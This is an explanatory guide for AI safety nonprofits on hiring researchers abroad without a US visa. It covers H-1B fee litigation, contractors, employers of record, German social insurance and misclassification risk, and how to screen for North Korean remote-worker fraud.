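# Hiring AI safety researchers abroad when a visa is out of reach: contractors, employers of record and overseas offices

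## Why some researchers cannot join the main offices, and how they can be employed abroad

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most AI safety researchers work for a few large AI companies, for universities or for small nonprofits. Many of these employers keep most of their research staff in one main office, or hub, usually in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. They recruit from a much wider area, and some of the people they want cannot move to the hub, most often because they cannot get a work visa in time or at a price the employer can afford. An organization can still take these people on where they live, through one of several legal arrangements that differ in who the legal employer is, who owes tax and what can go wrong.

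A hypothetical nonprofit in Berkeley with 30 staff tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It wants to hire an evaluations engineer, at $150,000 a year, to build the software that runs those tests. She is an Indian citizen living in Berlin on a German residence permit tied to work. Both sides would like her to move to Berkeley, but she would need a US work visa, which for a professional is usually the H-1B.

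### How the H-1B works

The employer starts by filing a petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) for a named person and a job that requires specialised training. If USCIS approves the petition and the person lives abroad, she then uses the approval to apply for the visa at a US consulate, a step lawyers call consular processing.

Most employers compete for a limited number of H-1B visas. Congress allows 85,000 a year, including 20,000 reserved for people with advanced US degrees, and each lasts three to six years, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas*. Demand normally exceeds the cap, so employers register candidates in March and USCIS draws from the registrations. Successful candidates can start work on 1 October, when the US fiscal year begins.

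The H-1B draw used to give every candidate the same chance. Since 27 February 2026 it has favoured higher-paid candidates, as Particle.news reported in *Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection Set for FY 2027*. The US Department of Labor sorts salaries into four levels for each occupation and area. A candidate at Level IV, the highest, goes into the draw four times, one at Level III three times, one at Level II twice and one at Level I once. The law firm Fragomen described the same weights before the government published the final rule. Four entries at most quadruple a candidate's chance, and no number of entries guarantees a visa. Because the levels follow local pay, a $150,000 salary gets a candidate fewer entries in Berkeley than in most of the country.

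Some employers do not have to enter the draw. The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists universities, nonprofit research organisations and government research organisations as cap-exempt, which means that their petitions do not count against the 85,000 and that they can file at any time of year. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has used cap-exempt visas. Charitable status alone is not enough for the exemption. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) warned that a new fee on capped petitions would apply to employers "regardless of company size or nonprofit status" but not to the cap-exempt categories. A nonprofit has to qualify as a research organisation, and one that mainly runs training courses or lobbies legislators may well not qualify.

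A researcher's nationality can keep them out of the US, whoever the employer is. President Trump barred or limited entry by nationals of 19 countries in June 2025 and added more countries that December. India was on neither list, so the engineer's nationality is not what stops her. The State Department has also paused immigrant visas for nationals of 75 countries, according to Texas State University's immigration news. These visas are for permanent residence, so the pause does not block an H-1B, but it can affect a researcher who hopes to settle in the US.

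Timing is already a serious obstacle for the engineer in Berlin. If the nonprofit is subject to the cap, it cannot register her until March 2027, and she cannot start before October 2027 even if she gets a place. Since September 2025, the employer has also had to check whether the petition will cost an extra six-figure sum.

### The six-figure fee

An H-1B used to cost an employer between $2,000 and $5,000, by Stan's figures. President Trump signed Proclamation 10973 on 19 September 2025, arguing that employers had exploited the programme to replace Americans with lower-paid staff (White House, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2025). Consulates could issue an H-1B on any petition filed from 21 September only if a $100,000 payment accompanied the petition (State Department, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2025). The proclamation was to last twelve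 months.

For a month, it was unclear whom the $100,000 H-1B fee covered. USCIS answered most of the open questions in guidance issued on 20 October. Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025), which has been kept up to date, summarises that guidance. The fee applied to new petitions for people outside the United States who had no valid H-1B visa. It did not apply to someone already in the country, such as a student, whose employer obtained a change of status for them. But if the student left the country while the request was pending, the employer owed the fee.

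UC Santa Cruz, in *USCIS guidance on the new $100,000 H-1B fee*, told its departments that the fee also applied to cap-exempt employers, including universities and other research organisations, when they filed new petitions for workers abroad. The Secretary of Homeland Security could grant an exception only in "extraordinarily rare circumstances". The employer had to show, among other things, that the person's presence was in the national interest and that no American was available for the role.

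In the first court ruling on the fee, on 23 December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell rejected a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and held that the president had the power to impose it, Fortune (2025) reported. The Chamber appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case in March 2026. Two of its judges appeared uneasy with the government's argument that no court could review the proclamation, according to Law360's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of Ameri, et al*.

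Judge Leo Sorokin, in Massachusetts, reached the opposite conclusion in a suit brought by a coalition of states, and on 8 June 2026 he set the policy aside entirely. As the immigration lawyer Upadhyay (2026) explains in *The $100,000 H-1B Fee and the September 20 Cliff*, Sorokin found that the payment was in effect a tax, which the executive had no authority to levy, and that the government had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules.

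A temporary stay on 12 June let USCIS collect the fee again for six weeks, according to the dated updates in the University of Michigan's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026). On 24 July the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, refused to keep the fee in place during the government's appeal, Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Upadhyay points out that the judgment created no way to get a refund, so employers who had paid had no obvious remedy.

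In July the First Circuit declined to suspend Judge Sorokin's ruling, but it has not yet decided the appeal. Brown University, in *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026), mistakenly told its students and scholars that the court had upheld the ruling. The judges thought the government had not shown that it was likely to win, which suggests they lean against it. Brown Immigration Law expects the appeal to continue into 2027, and expects the government to go to the Supreme Court if it loses.

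Meanwhile the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), of which USCIS is a part, sought a similar fee by another route. On 25 August 2026 it proposed a rule, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), that would charge $103,265 for every petition subject to the cap. DHS calculated the fee by taking the government's yearly spending on the immigration work it wants to fund, about $8.78 billion, and dividing it by the 85,000 visas under the cap. Elizabeth Ricci, an immigration attorney whom Osmonbekov (2026) interviewed for *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*, objected that the calculation undermines itself. DHS counts on employers to pay the fee, but also defends it by saying that fewer of them will sponsor anyone.

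Unlike the old fee, the new one would spare cap-exempt organisations but apply to people already in the United States. Cardman (2026), in *$103,265 Fee Planned for All Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions*, notes that a change of status would bring no exemption. Stan reported that students in the country would be exempt, but the text of the proposal covers all cap-subject petitions, so a Bay Area nonprofit that hopes to keep a recent graduate should not rely on an exemption.

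Ricci thinks this version has a better chance in court because DHS is using its power to set fees and has asked for public comment first. That answers the procedural complaint against the 2025 payment, which Judge Sorokin also found to be an illegal tax, as Bloomberg News reported in *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026). A court could still call the new fee a tax, because it would make one group of employers pay towards the immigration work of six agencies, much of which has nothing to do with their petitions.

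Most recently, on 18 September 2026, President Trump renewed the original proclamation for another year, as Reuters reported in *Trump extends restrictions on H-1B non-immigrant visa program by another year* (2026). The same month his administration told federal agencies to scrutinise H-1B employers that had laid off US workers, according to Law360's *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits*.

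### What an employer owes in December 2026

An employer that files this month pays the ordinary fees and neither six-figure charge. The renewal extends the $100,000 policy to 21 September 2027, but Judge Sorokin's order already blocks that policy, so USCIS still cannot collect the charge, as Brown Immigration Law explained three days after the renewal. That protection ends if the order does. The $103,265 charge is still a proposal. DHS may finalise it around the end of the year. According to Ogletree Deakins, it would then apply to cap-subject petitions filed in 2027.

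How much this helps the Berkeley nonprofit depends on whether it is cap-exempt. If it is, it can petition for the engineer now without owing the $100,000 surcharge. It has a reason to file soon, because a higher court could reinstate the surcharge. The surcharge would then apply to any new petition for her, since she lives abroad and cap-exempt employers are not exempt from it.

If the nonprofit is subject to the cap, it cannot use the gap in the fees, because it has to wait for the draw in March. The $103,265 fee may be in force by the time it can petition in spring 2027. That is 69% of the engineer's yearly salary, or about $34,000 a year over a first visa of three years. DHS wants its fee paid "in addition to all other applicable fees or payments", so if the government won its appeal, the nonprofit could in principle owe both charges, or $203,265 for one hire. DHS estimated that the new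 fee would have a significant economic impact on 11,051 small employers, 76% of those it analysed.

A multinational in this position can place the person in an office abroad, and the Wharton economist Britta Glennon told Osmonbekov that many do. A charity with 30 staff and one office cannot do this, but it can hire the engineer where she already lives.

### Four ways to engage someone who stays abroad

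The simplest arrangement is to hire her as a **contractor**, a self-employed person who invoices for services and has no employment contract with the client. The nonprofit agrees with her on what she will deliver, she decides how and when to do it, and she pays her own income tax and social insurance. The danger is misclassification, which means treating someone as a contractor when they legally count as an employee in their country. Courts and agencies look at how the person works in practice, so a contract that calls the engineer independent will not help much if she attends the daily stand-up, takes tasks from a Berkeley manager and has no other clients.

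An **employer of record (EOR)** is a company that legally employs a worker in a given country for a client that directs the work. The engineer would have a German employment contract with the EOR and take her instructions from Berkeley. The EOR would run payroll, withhold her income tax and pay the employer's social contributions, then bill the nonprofit for the total plus a fee.

The nonprofit could also set up its own **legal entity** in Germany, meaning a company, charity or registered branch through which it can employ people there. The entity employs her, unless it is a branch, in which case the nonprofit itself is the employer. Either way, the nonprofit directs her work through the entity. The entity runs the payroll, withholds her tax and files its own accounts and tax returns, which is a lot of administrative work for a single engineer.

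Finally, a researcher can take a job at an **existing overseas office**. The legal employer is normally a local company that the organisation already owns, and it handles tax through its payroll. A manager in that office or at the hub directs the work. The frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, can offer such jobs, but the Berkeley nonprofit cannot, so the engineer would have to work for another organisation. She may also have to move, for example from Berlin to an office in London. One attraction of such a job is the possibility of a later intracompany transfer to the US on an L-1 visa, which is for staff of a related foreign entity.

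| Route | Legal employer | Who directs the work | Who pays tax on the person's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | None | The contractor, within an agreed task | The contractor |
| EOR | The EOR | The client | The EOR, through payroll |
| Own legal entity | The entity, or the organisation itself if it is a branch | The organisation | The entity, through payroll |
| Existing overseas office | Usually the organisation's local company | A manager there or at the hub | The local company, through payroll |

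The last column covers only the tax on what the person earns. The organisation may also owe tax on its profits if its presence in the country is substantial enough to count as a permanent establishment. Using a contractor or an EOR does not rule this out, because tax authorities look at what the organisation does in the country and from where. One person who works from a fixed place or concludes contracts on the organisation's behalf is sometimes enough.

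None of the four routes requires an H-1B, because the work takes place outside the United States, but each requires the right to work in the country where the person lives. A German citizen in Berlin has that right automatically. The engineer can do only the work her permit allows, and a permit for employment does not by itself allow self-employment. The contractor route, which looks simplest from Berkeley, could therefore breach her conditions of stay. A job with an EOR is employment, but it is still a change of employer, and she may have to clear it with the immigration office before she resigns from her current job.

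## Choosing between a visa, a remote job and another office

An employer can narrow down these routes by answering six questions in order. The first few answers may be enough to choose a route before anyone pays a lawyer or a payroll company.

1. Can the employer sponsor a visa with a fair chance of success? If so, the person moves to the hub and the other questions matter only as a fallback.
2. Does the work have to happen in person? If it does and there is no visa, the employer needs an office in a country that will admit the person.
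3. May the person reach the necessary systems and data from abroad? If not, the employer has to change the job or drop the idea.
4. Where does the person already have the right to work?
5. How long will the job last? A few months of work rarely justifies the arrangements that suit a permanent post.
6. How many other people will the employer hire in that country? A legal entity makes more sense for ten people than for one.

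The answer to the first question depends on when the engineer could start as well as on the odds of getting a visa. If the Berkeley nonprofit is cap-exempt, it has a good chance of getting the engineer a visa soon. If not, a visa that starts in October 2027 is little help to a team that needs its test software by spring.

### How real employers set their visa and attendance rules

METR, the Berkeley nonprofit with cap-exempt visas, is the real employer most like the invented one. In its job advertisements, METR (2026) asks technical staff to be in the office three to five days a week and tells people without US work authorisation that it "can likely sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B visa". It is much less willing to sponsor non-technical staff and expects to try only for exceptional candidates.

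Because METR can usually sponsor a visa, it can require staff to work in person and still hire many of the foreign candidates it wants. It loses people from countries under a US entry ban and people who will not move to California. It also has to pay Bay Area wages, $285,548 to $503,116 a year for technical staff, plus a moving stipend. The bottom of that range is almost twice what the hypothetical nonprofit is offering. On that budget, the nonprofit will struggle to hire engineers who can already work in the US, so candidates abroad are worth more to it than to METR.

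METR has made exceptions to its attendance rule for people who are hard to find. In 2025 it was "open to remote for exceptional candidates", according to its job advert *Senior Software Engineer*. In August 2026 it was looking for people to investigate security incidents involving AI, at $402,048 to $578,583 a year. It preferred them to work in Berkeley but was "happy to be flexible", according to its advert *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. A researcher abroad with a rare skill should ask about exceptions before she treats an attendance rule as final.

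Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate), gives candidates two countries where they can try for a visa. It sponsors visas in the UK and the US and pays the fees, but does not guarantee sponsorship for every role or candidate, according to its job listing *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*. Most of its staff work from London or San Francisco, and jobs are in person by default, with some flexibility while people relocate, according to *Careers at Apollo*.

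The London office is useful because Apollo Research aims to have new staff start within three months of applying, and a capped H-1B cannot meet that schedule for most of the year. Apollo grants its staff equity, which a nonprofit cannot do, so it probably cannot use METR's exemption. Someone who cannot get a visa to work in San Francisco may still get one for London. But Apollo has to pay rent and run payroll for two offices, and it loses good people who want to stay in Berlin. In autumn 2025 it would consider partly remote work only "in rare situations", according to its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*.

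Anthropic asks for less time in the office. It expects all staff to be there at least 25% of the time, and some who live far from the Bay Area come in for one week a month, according to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*. This helps an engineer in Denver but does little for one in Berlin, because even a week of ordinary work in San Francisco requires permission to work in the US. Some teams are also stricter than the general rule. Anthropic has advertised a model-training job in London that requires five days a week in the office, and an alignment research job in the same city with the usual 25% minimum.

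Anthropic tells applicants that it cannot get a visa for every role and every candidate. Once it has made an offer, it promises "every reasonable effort" to get one and retains an immigration lawyer to help, according to its job advertisement *Immigration Coordinator*. That job, managing visa and green card cases in-house, adds $115,000 to $130,000 a year to the cost. A large company can spread that salary over hundreds of cases, but for a nonprofit with 30 staff it would equal about 80% of the engineer's salary.

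Other employers let people work remotely. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, hires in most countries if people's hours overlap with the Berkeley working day by two hours, according to its advertisement *Senior Research Engineer*. The research group Epoch AI also hires remotely. In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, advertised an engineering job that paid $160,000 to $210,000 and that people could do from anywhere in the world. The institute would not sponsor visas and would hire anyone outside the US as an independent contractor, according to Jobera's *AI Safety Argumentation Platform Research Engineer* (2026).

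That policy is open to far more people, and even its top salary is well below METR's lowest. But the contractor rule excludes some of them, including anyone whose permit, like the engineer's, may not cover self-employment. Remote employers also lose candidates who apply mainly to move to the US. They spend part of their salary savings on flights and on whoever runs payroll abroad.

The invented nonprofit might reasonably prefer METR's rule, but it doesn't need it, because its engineer will write software and doesn't have to be in a particular building to do that. Berlin is nine hours ahead of Berkeley, so two hours of overlap would mean working until about eight in the evening. She may not love that, but many people accept it.

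### Which work can leave the main office

Someone may be able to do a job from anywhere but still need material that should stay in the main office. In safety research, whether they need such material depends largely on whose models they use and whether those models are available to the public.

Plenty of useful work needs nothing secret. According to *AI Safety Fellow*, a listing on an effective altruism website, the Anthropic Fellows Program pays outside researchers to do four months of safety research with open-source models and public APIs, which let any customer query a model. Fellows may work remotely, but they must be in the US, the UK or Canada and have their own work authorisation there. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for them. The engineer could not take part from Berlin. Since the fellows use public models, this limit probably has more to do with employment and tax law than with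 secrecy.

Apollo Research tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before their release. It recruited its evaluation engineers for London, and their work is close to what the Berkeley nonprofit has in mind. They run a round of tests on the major labs' models every couple of weeks, and may learn what a model can do while the lab is still deciding whether to release it.

METR's incident investigators need even more access. METR embeds them in a frontier lab for up to several weeks at a time, usually with one to four colleagues, to reconstruct what went wrong or attack the systems that monitor the lab's AI agents. This makes the job one of the least suitable in the field for someone who cannot enter the US.

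Test material can be sensitive even when the model is public. If an evaluation's questions leak onto the internet, developers may train on them by accident, and a later model's high score will then mean very little. Unpublished notes on how to get a model to help with a cyberattack are dangerous no matter who has them.

A lab that lends out an unreleased model can restrict by contract who may use it, from which country and on what equipment. Some confidentiality agreements may also treat a contractor, or someone legally employed by an EOR, as an outsider. Before the nonprofit makes the engineer an offer, it should tell its partner labs how it plans to engage her and ask whether their terms allow it.

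US export controls can also restrict access. They limit sending certain technology abroad, and showing that technology to a foreign national inside the US also counts as an export. If the engineer's work involved controlled technology, bringing her to Berkeley would not solve the problem, because she would still be an Indian citizen. Published research and open-source code generally fall outside these rules.

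Her job can be split fairly well between Berlin and Berkeley. METR runs its evaluations on Inspect, an open-source tool, with its own software built around it. She could develop that sort of software in Berlin using public models and practice tasks. Colleagues in Berkeley would keep the credentials for unreleased models, run the real tests and send her error reports with the models' answers removed. This will slow things down. If she needs to know at 10 a.m. in Berlin why a confidential test crashed, everyone who could look will be asleep, because it is 1 a.m. in Berkeley.

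The split would fail if she also ran the nonprofit's computing infrastructure. METR's infrastructure engineer manages user accounts and permissions across its cloud services, code and internal network, so whoever holds that job can get into most of its systems. The invented nonprofit should keep those duties with someone in Berkeley, at least at first.

### Checking who a remote candidate is

An employer that has never met a candidate also has to make sure that the person on the screen is the one who will do the work. North Korea has thousands of state-controlled technology workers trying to get remote jobs at Western companies under false identities, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate that the schemes bring in $800 million a year. The FBI believes the North Korean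 government takes 85 to 90% of what the workers earn.

Many fraudulent remote workers rely on a laptop farm, a home where an accomplice keeps employers' laptops online so that the worker can operate them from abroad. Matthew Knoot ran one in Nashville from about July 2022 to August 2023. Companies mailed laptops there for a new hire they knew as "Andrew M.", a stolen identity. Knoot installed remote-access software without permission, and a North Korean in China did the job while appearing to be in Tennessee. At least four companies hired through the farm. Together they paid more than $250,000 in wages and then over $500,000 to audit and repair their systems, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (2026).

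Other cases were larger. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced sentences for two men whose scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies and made over $5 million. In September, federal agents seized 187 laptops and other devices in raids on more than 40 homes in Texas. In October, prosecutors charged two more Americans with helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

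None of these accounts names an AI safety organisation among the victims, but a nonprofit that handles unreleased models could lose confidential data as well as the salary it pays. The FBI says that these workers almost always take data out, because most of them have to record their screens to show their managers what they did that day. Even an impostor with no intention of stealing would therefore be recording a confidential model's answers. The Justice Department has described others who deliberately took export-controlled US military technology from an employer. In July 2026, the United States and ten allied countries warned that employers may also be breaking the law by paying these workers. Japan's Ministry of Finance published the joint notice as *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026).

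The FBI (2025) advises employers to confirm past jobs and degrees directly with the companies and universities. In video interviews, employers can ask candidates to show an unobscured background, point the camera out of a window and answer questions about the place outside. They should also keep pictures of the candidate, because sometimes one person passes the interview and another turns up to work. The FBI also suggests asking candidates to wave a hand in front of their face, which may disrupt an AI-generated video. Video generators have improved since that advice was published in July 2025, so passing the hand test is only weak evidence that the video is real.

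Meeting in person is better, though North Korean workers also pay stand-ins to attend in-person meetings, according to the joint notice. A stand-in will have more trouble with a working visit. METR's hiring process can include an in-person work trial of about two days, and it reimburses travel, subject to visa restrictions, according to METR's *Careers*. Two days of solving problems alongside future colleagues is hard to fake, and they will notice if a different person joins the first team call. The Berkeley nonprofit could send one of its engineers to Berlin for a trial, which would cost a few thousand dollars, and the candidate would not need a US visa. It should check that her permit allows a trial before it pays her for one.

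The FBI also tells employers to send a laptop only to the address on the worker's identity documents, or to ask for more evidence if the worker wants it sent elsewhere. Employers should withhold access to all systems until the background check is complete, according to the same guidance. The engineer's Indian passport may well show an address in India, but Germany makes residents register where they live, so she can show an official certificate of her Berlin address instead.

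After she starts, the nonprofit should watch for remote-access software it did not install, devices that let someone else control her keyboard and screen, and repeated changes to her bank account. The FBI calls this layering of checks "identity in depth" and stresses that no single sign is enough to identify a North Korean worker. Each sign in the joint notice, such as offering to work below the market rate or asking for payment in cryptocurrency, has an innocent explanation on its own.

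That matters for honest applicants, especially this one. The same FBI notice reports that North Korean workers pass assignments to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, and a careless recruiter could become wary of Indians as a result. The FBI also warns that lists of suspect names are unreliable and block qualified people, and that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate staff. The nonprofit should run the same checks on every remote hire and have a person review any alert before acting on it.

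Even if the nonprofit uses an EOR, only the nonprofit can check that the person who passed its interviews is the one writing its code. An EOR can check the identity documents and tax details it needs to run payroll, and these are useful evidence. But the FBI warns that companies that obtain workers through another firm are more exposed, because they are less directly involved in the hiring. Erick Prince, one of the men sentenced in 2026, used his own company to supply supposedly "certified" workers who he knew were abroad and using false identities.

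METR reports that people have falsely claimed to recruit for it, so candidates should confirm any offer through an address on the employer's own website before sending anyone their passports.

### The engineer's shortlist

The nonprofit now knows that the work can be done in Berlin if the labs agree and the confidential runs stay in Berkeley. The fourth question is where she has the right to work. She can work in India and, within the limits of her permit, in Germany. The list of possible employers and offices would be quite different if she were a British or Canadian citizen, so employers should ask about every citizenship and permanent residence that a candidate or their spouse holds.

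India therefore remains a fallback if her German permit fails. It would be a poor first choice because she lives in Berlin and India is 13 and a half hours ahead of Berkeley in winter. A London job with Apollo or Anthropic would need a UK visa, and the nonprofit would lose her to another employer.

The fifth answer is that the nonprofit wants her permanently. For a three-month project, it might look for a contractor who already had the right to be self-employed, but using a contractor for a permanent post brings back the risk of misclassification. The length of the job also matters to her, because her permit is tied to work and she would take a real risk by resigning for a stopgap that ends after six months. If a cap-exempt H-1B looks likely within a few months, she may do better to keep her current job until the visa arrives, and the nonprofit may not need a German arrangement.

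As for the sixth question, it has no plans to hire anyone else in Germany, which rules out a German entity for now. If it later expects to recruit several more people in Berlin, it should look at the costs again before committing to a separate EOR fee for each.

If the nonprofit is cap-exempt, the H-1B is its first choice, and a job through an EOR in Germany is the backup in case the visa stalls. If it is subject to the cap, it should first try to employ her through an EOR, and also enter her in the March draw in case she later wants to move. Hiring her as a contractor is the last choice in either case, and is an option only if the German immigration office gives her permission to be self-employed.

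## Hiring a researcher abroad as a contractor

Small nonprofits often try contracting first, although it is the last choice for the engineer in Berlin. FAR.AI used contractors in its early years, and the Future of Life Institute has offered a remote job as a contract position. The two sides can agree on terms within a week. The nonprofit doesn't have to run a foreign payroll or pay an intermediary, and it can take on someone in a country where no employer of record operates. However, the contractor has to be independent in practice, and most full-time researchers are not.

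### The contract, the US tax form and the invoices

The paperwork starts with a scope of work, which sets out what the contractor will deliver, by when and at what price. It should describe a project, such as "Build software that runs 200 practice tasks, by 30 April, for $40,000." A scope like "Support the evaluations team for 40 hours a week" describes a job and would count against the nonprofit in a German audit. The contract adds the currency, payment dates, confidentiality and notice. It should also let her set her own hours and take other clients, provided the nonprofit will allow this in practice.

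The contract needs a separate clause on intellectual property. Under US law an employer owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs, but a contractor normally keeps hers until she signs it over. In Germany an author cannot transfer copyright and can only grant rights to use the work. The clause should therefore assign whatever rights the researcher can transfer and give the nonprofit an exclusive, permanent, worldwide licence to the rest. The licence should cover changing and publishing the code, or the nonprofit may be unable to release its own test software as open source.

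Before the first payment, the engineer completes Form W-8BEN to certify that she is not a US person for tax purposes, and the nonprofit keeps it on file. The nonprofit withholds nothing from her pay, because pay for work done in Berlin is foreign income. Pay for services generally comes from the place where the person does the work, wherever the client is based, according to the IRS's *Source of income*. The form's questions about tax treaties make some contractors fear that they will lose 30% of their pay, but Sempere (2024), in *No, the country of “no taxation without representation” doesn’t take a 30%*, went through the statute and found that the 30% applies only to income from US sources. The engineer can leave the treaty section blank. Sempere, who checked this with the nonprofit Rethink Priorities, explains that organisations want the form mainly as a record that the person lives outside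 the US. They also do not have to report such payments to the IRS, according to *Foreign Source Payments*, a US college's instructions for paying contractors.

If she works in the US, even briefly, part of her pay becomes US income, because the IRS divides the pay by days worked. If she spent five of her 230 working days at a team retreat in Berkeley, $3,261 of her $150,000 would be US income. The nonprofit would have to withhold 30% of that, or $978, unless she claimed an exemption under the US–German tax treaty. She could not use the exception in US law for short-term visitors who earn up to $3,000, because her client is American and has no office abroad.

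She then sends invoices, ideally as she finishes each piece of work, because an identical invoice for $12,500 every month looks a lot like a salary. The nonprofit pays them by bank transfer.

### What the contractor has to handle alone

The engineer would have to register with the German tax office, which usually collects income tax from self-employed people in quarterly advances. She must also have health insurance and would pay all of it herself. Public insurance, including sick pay and long-term care, would cost her about €15,100 a year if she has no children, at the rates in Arbeitgeberverband Lüneburg's *Rechengrößen in der Sozialversicherung 2026* (2025).

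She would probably owe pension contributions too. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, explained in 2007 that self-employed people with one main client and no staff must pay into the state scheme. That rule still applies, and the standard contribution is now about €8,800 a year, although newly self-employed people can ask for an exemption of up to three years. *Rentenpflicht für Selbstständige*, from the VGSD, an association of self-employed people, reports that a draft law from the German labour ministry would extend compulsory pension cover to almost everyone who becomes self-employed from 1 January 2027, with the duty starting in 2030. The VGSD expects the draft to reach the cabinet on 16 December. The law would change more for contractors with several clients than for the engineer, who probably has to contribute under the current rule.

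A contractor gets no paid holidays and usually cannot claim unemployment benefit when the work ends. A German employer would pay about €18,000 a year in contributions on top of a $150,000 salary, so if the nonprofit offers a contractor $150,000, it is offering her less than an employee on the same salary would get. A fair fee would add that €18,000 and enough to cover about five weeks of leave.

### How courts and agencies decide who is an employee

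Under German social insurance law, the two main signs of employment are working to instructions and being integrated into the client's organisation (Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Viertes Buch Sozialgesetzbuch*). Officials look at all the circumstances together. *Selbständige Tätigkeit oder abhängige Beschäftigung* (2024), a guide from Deutsche Rentenversicherung, the state pension insurer that rules on doubtful cases, lists criteria that include whether the researcher carries her own business risk, has her own premises and is largely free to arrange her work and hours.

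Highly qualified people rarely get detailed orders, so the pension insurer reads "instructions" broadly for them. A specialist can meet the test just by taking part in the client's work process in a subordinate role. The engineer's manager never tells her how to write a function, but that would make little difference.

*Arbeitnehmer oder Selbstständiger?* (2025), a leaflet from the health insurer TK, lists frequent detailed reports to the client and a duty to use particular hardware and software among the warning signs that a contractor is really an employee. An organisation that tests unreleased models has good security reasons to issue a researcher a laptop, control her accounts and monitor what she installs, but each of these makes her look more like an employee.

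The insurer AOK gives only secondary weight to economic dependence, such as having a single client, because the statutory criteria are working under instructions and being integrated into the client's organisation. But working mainly for one client suggests that the researcher needs an employee's protection, according to the Informationsportal für Arbeitgeber (2022), an information service for employers. It also makes it harder to show that the researcher runs a business.

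Working from home does not reliably avoid the test either. Under the same German statute, people who do paid work for a business or charity in their own workplace can count as home workers, whom the insurers treat as employees. Frik (2021) describes a programmer who resigned because he was moving and, from 1992, continued developing the same system as a freelancer. The Federal Labour Court ruled in 2016 that he was a home worker, though not an ordinary employee.

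Courts do sometimes find that a contractor is self-employed. CMS's *Selbstständig trotz agiler Arbeit in einem Scrum-Team* describes a software developer who spent the first half of 2018 in a client's Scrum team, a group that plans its work together in short cycles. The pension insurer treated him as an employee, but a court found that he was self-employed. This suggests that daily contact with a team does not by itself make a contractor an employee. His project lasted six months, though, and the engineer's job is permanent. Stoffels (2020), in a legal opinion on outside IT specialists, found that Germany's highest labour and social courts had diverged on the test for employment, so a contractor who wins in one could still lose in the other.

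To decide whether someone is an employee, British courts start with a test from a 1968 case about a concrete delivery driver. A person is an employee if she must do the work herself in return for pay, the client has enough control over her, and the rest of the arrangement is consistent with employment. The Supreme Court applied this test in a 2024 case about football referees. UK law also has a category between employee and independent contractor, called "worker". Workers have a right to paid holiday and the minimum wage but no protection from unfair dismissal.

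British contractors who work through their own companies are subject to tax rules called IR35. Medium and large clients have to apply these rules, according to the EOR vendor Atlas HXM. But if the client has no presence in the UK, the contractor's own company must decide whether she should pay tax as an employee.

Canada has many safety researchers in Toronto and Montreal. Whether one of them is a contractor or an employee depends mainly on whether she is in business on her own account. The Supreme Court set out the factors in 2001: control, who owns the tools, whether she can hire helpers, and her chances of profit and loss. The tax agency also considers what both sides intended, but only if the facts match that intention. A contractor who depends on one client may be a "dependent contractor", in which case the client has to give her reasonable notice before ending the arrangement.

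The table applies the three tests to a full-time researcher with one client, set meetings and a manager.

| Fact | Germany | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager assigns and reviews her tasks | Works to instructions | Client has control | Client has control |
| She must attend team meetings | Integrated into the organisation | Further sign of control | Further sign of control |
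| The client issues her laptop and accounts | Integrated into the organisation | Weak sign of employment | Client owns the tools |
| She gets the same fee every month | No business risk | Consistent with employment | No chance of profit or loss |
| She has no other client | Secondary sign of employment | Consistent with employment | At least a dependent contractor |

She would very probably be an employee in all three countries, whatever the contract calls her.

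### What reclassification could cost after two years

Suppose the engineer works this way for two years and the German pension insurer then decides that she was an employee from the first day. German social insurance covers people employed in Germany wherever the employer is based. The exception for staff whom a foreign employer posts to Germany for a limited time doesn't apply to her, because the nonprofit hired her in Berlin.

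Each branch of insurance takes a percentage of pay up to a ceiling. The 2026 ceilings are €101,400 a year for pension and unemployment insurance and €69,750 for health and long-term care, according to GKV-Spitzenverband's *Grenzbeträge im Leistungs- und Beziehungsrecht 2026* (2026). The engineer's $150,000 is about €130,000, assuming $1.15 to the euro, which is well above both ceilings. Health insurance is not compulsory for an employee who earns more than €77,400, the 2026 limit in Volkswohl Bund's *Das Bundeskabinett beschließt die Sozialversicherungsrechengrößen 2026*. The insurers would therefore not demand health insurance arrears, but she could ask the nonprofit to pay the employer's share of her premiums.

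| What the nonprofit could owe, at 2026 rates | Per year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Pension insurance, 18.6% of €101,400 | €18,860 | €37,721 |
| Unemployment insurance, 2.6% of €101,400 | €2,636 | €5,273 |
| Insolvency levy, 0.15% of €101,400 | €152 | €304 |
| Late-payment surcharge, 1% a month | | about €5,000 |
| **Owed to the insurers** | | **about €48,300** |
| Employer's share of health and care premiums, if she claims it | up to €7,359 | up to €14,717 |
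| **Total** | | **about €63,000** |

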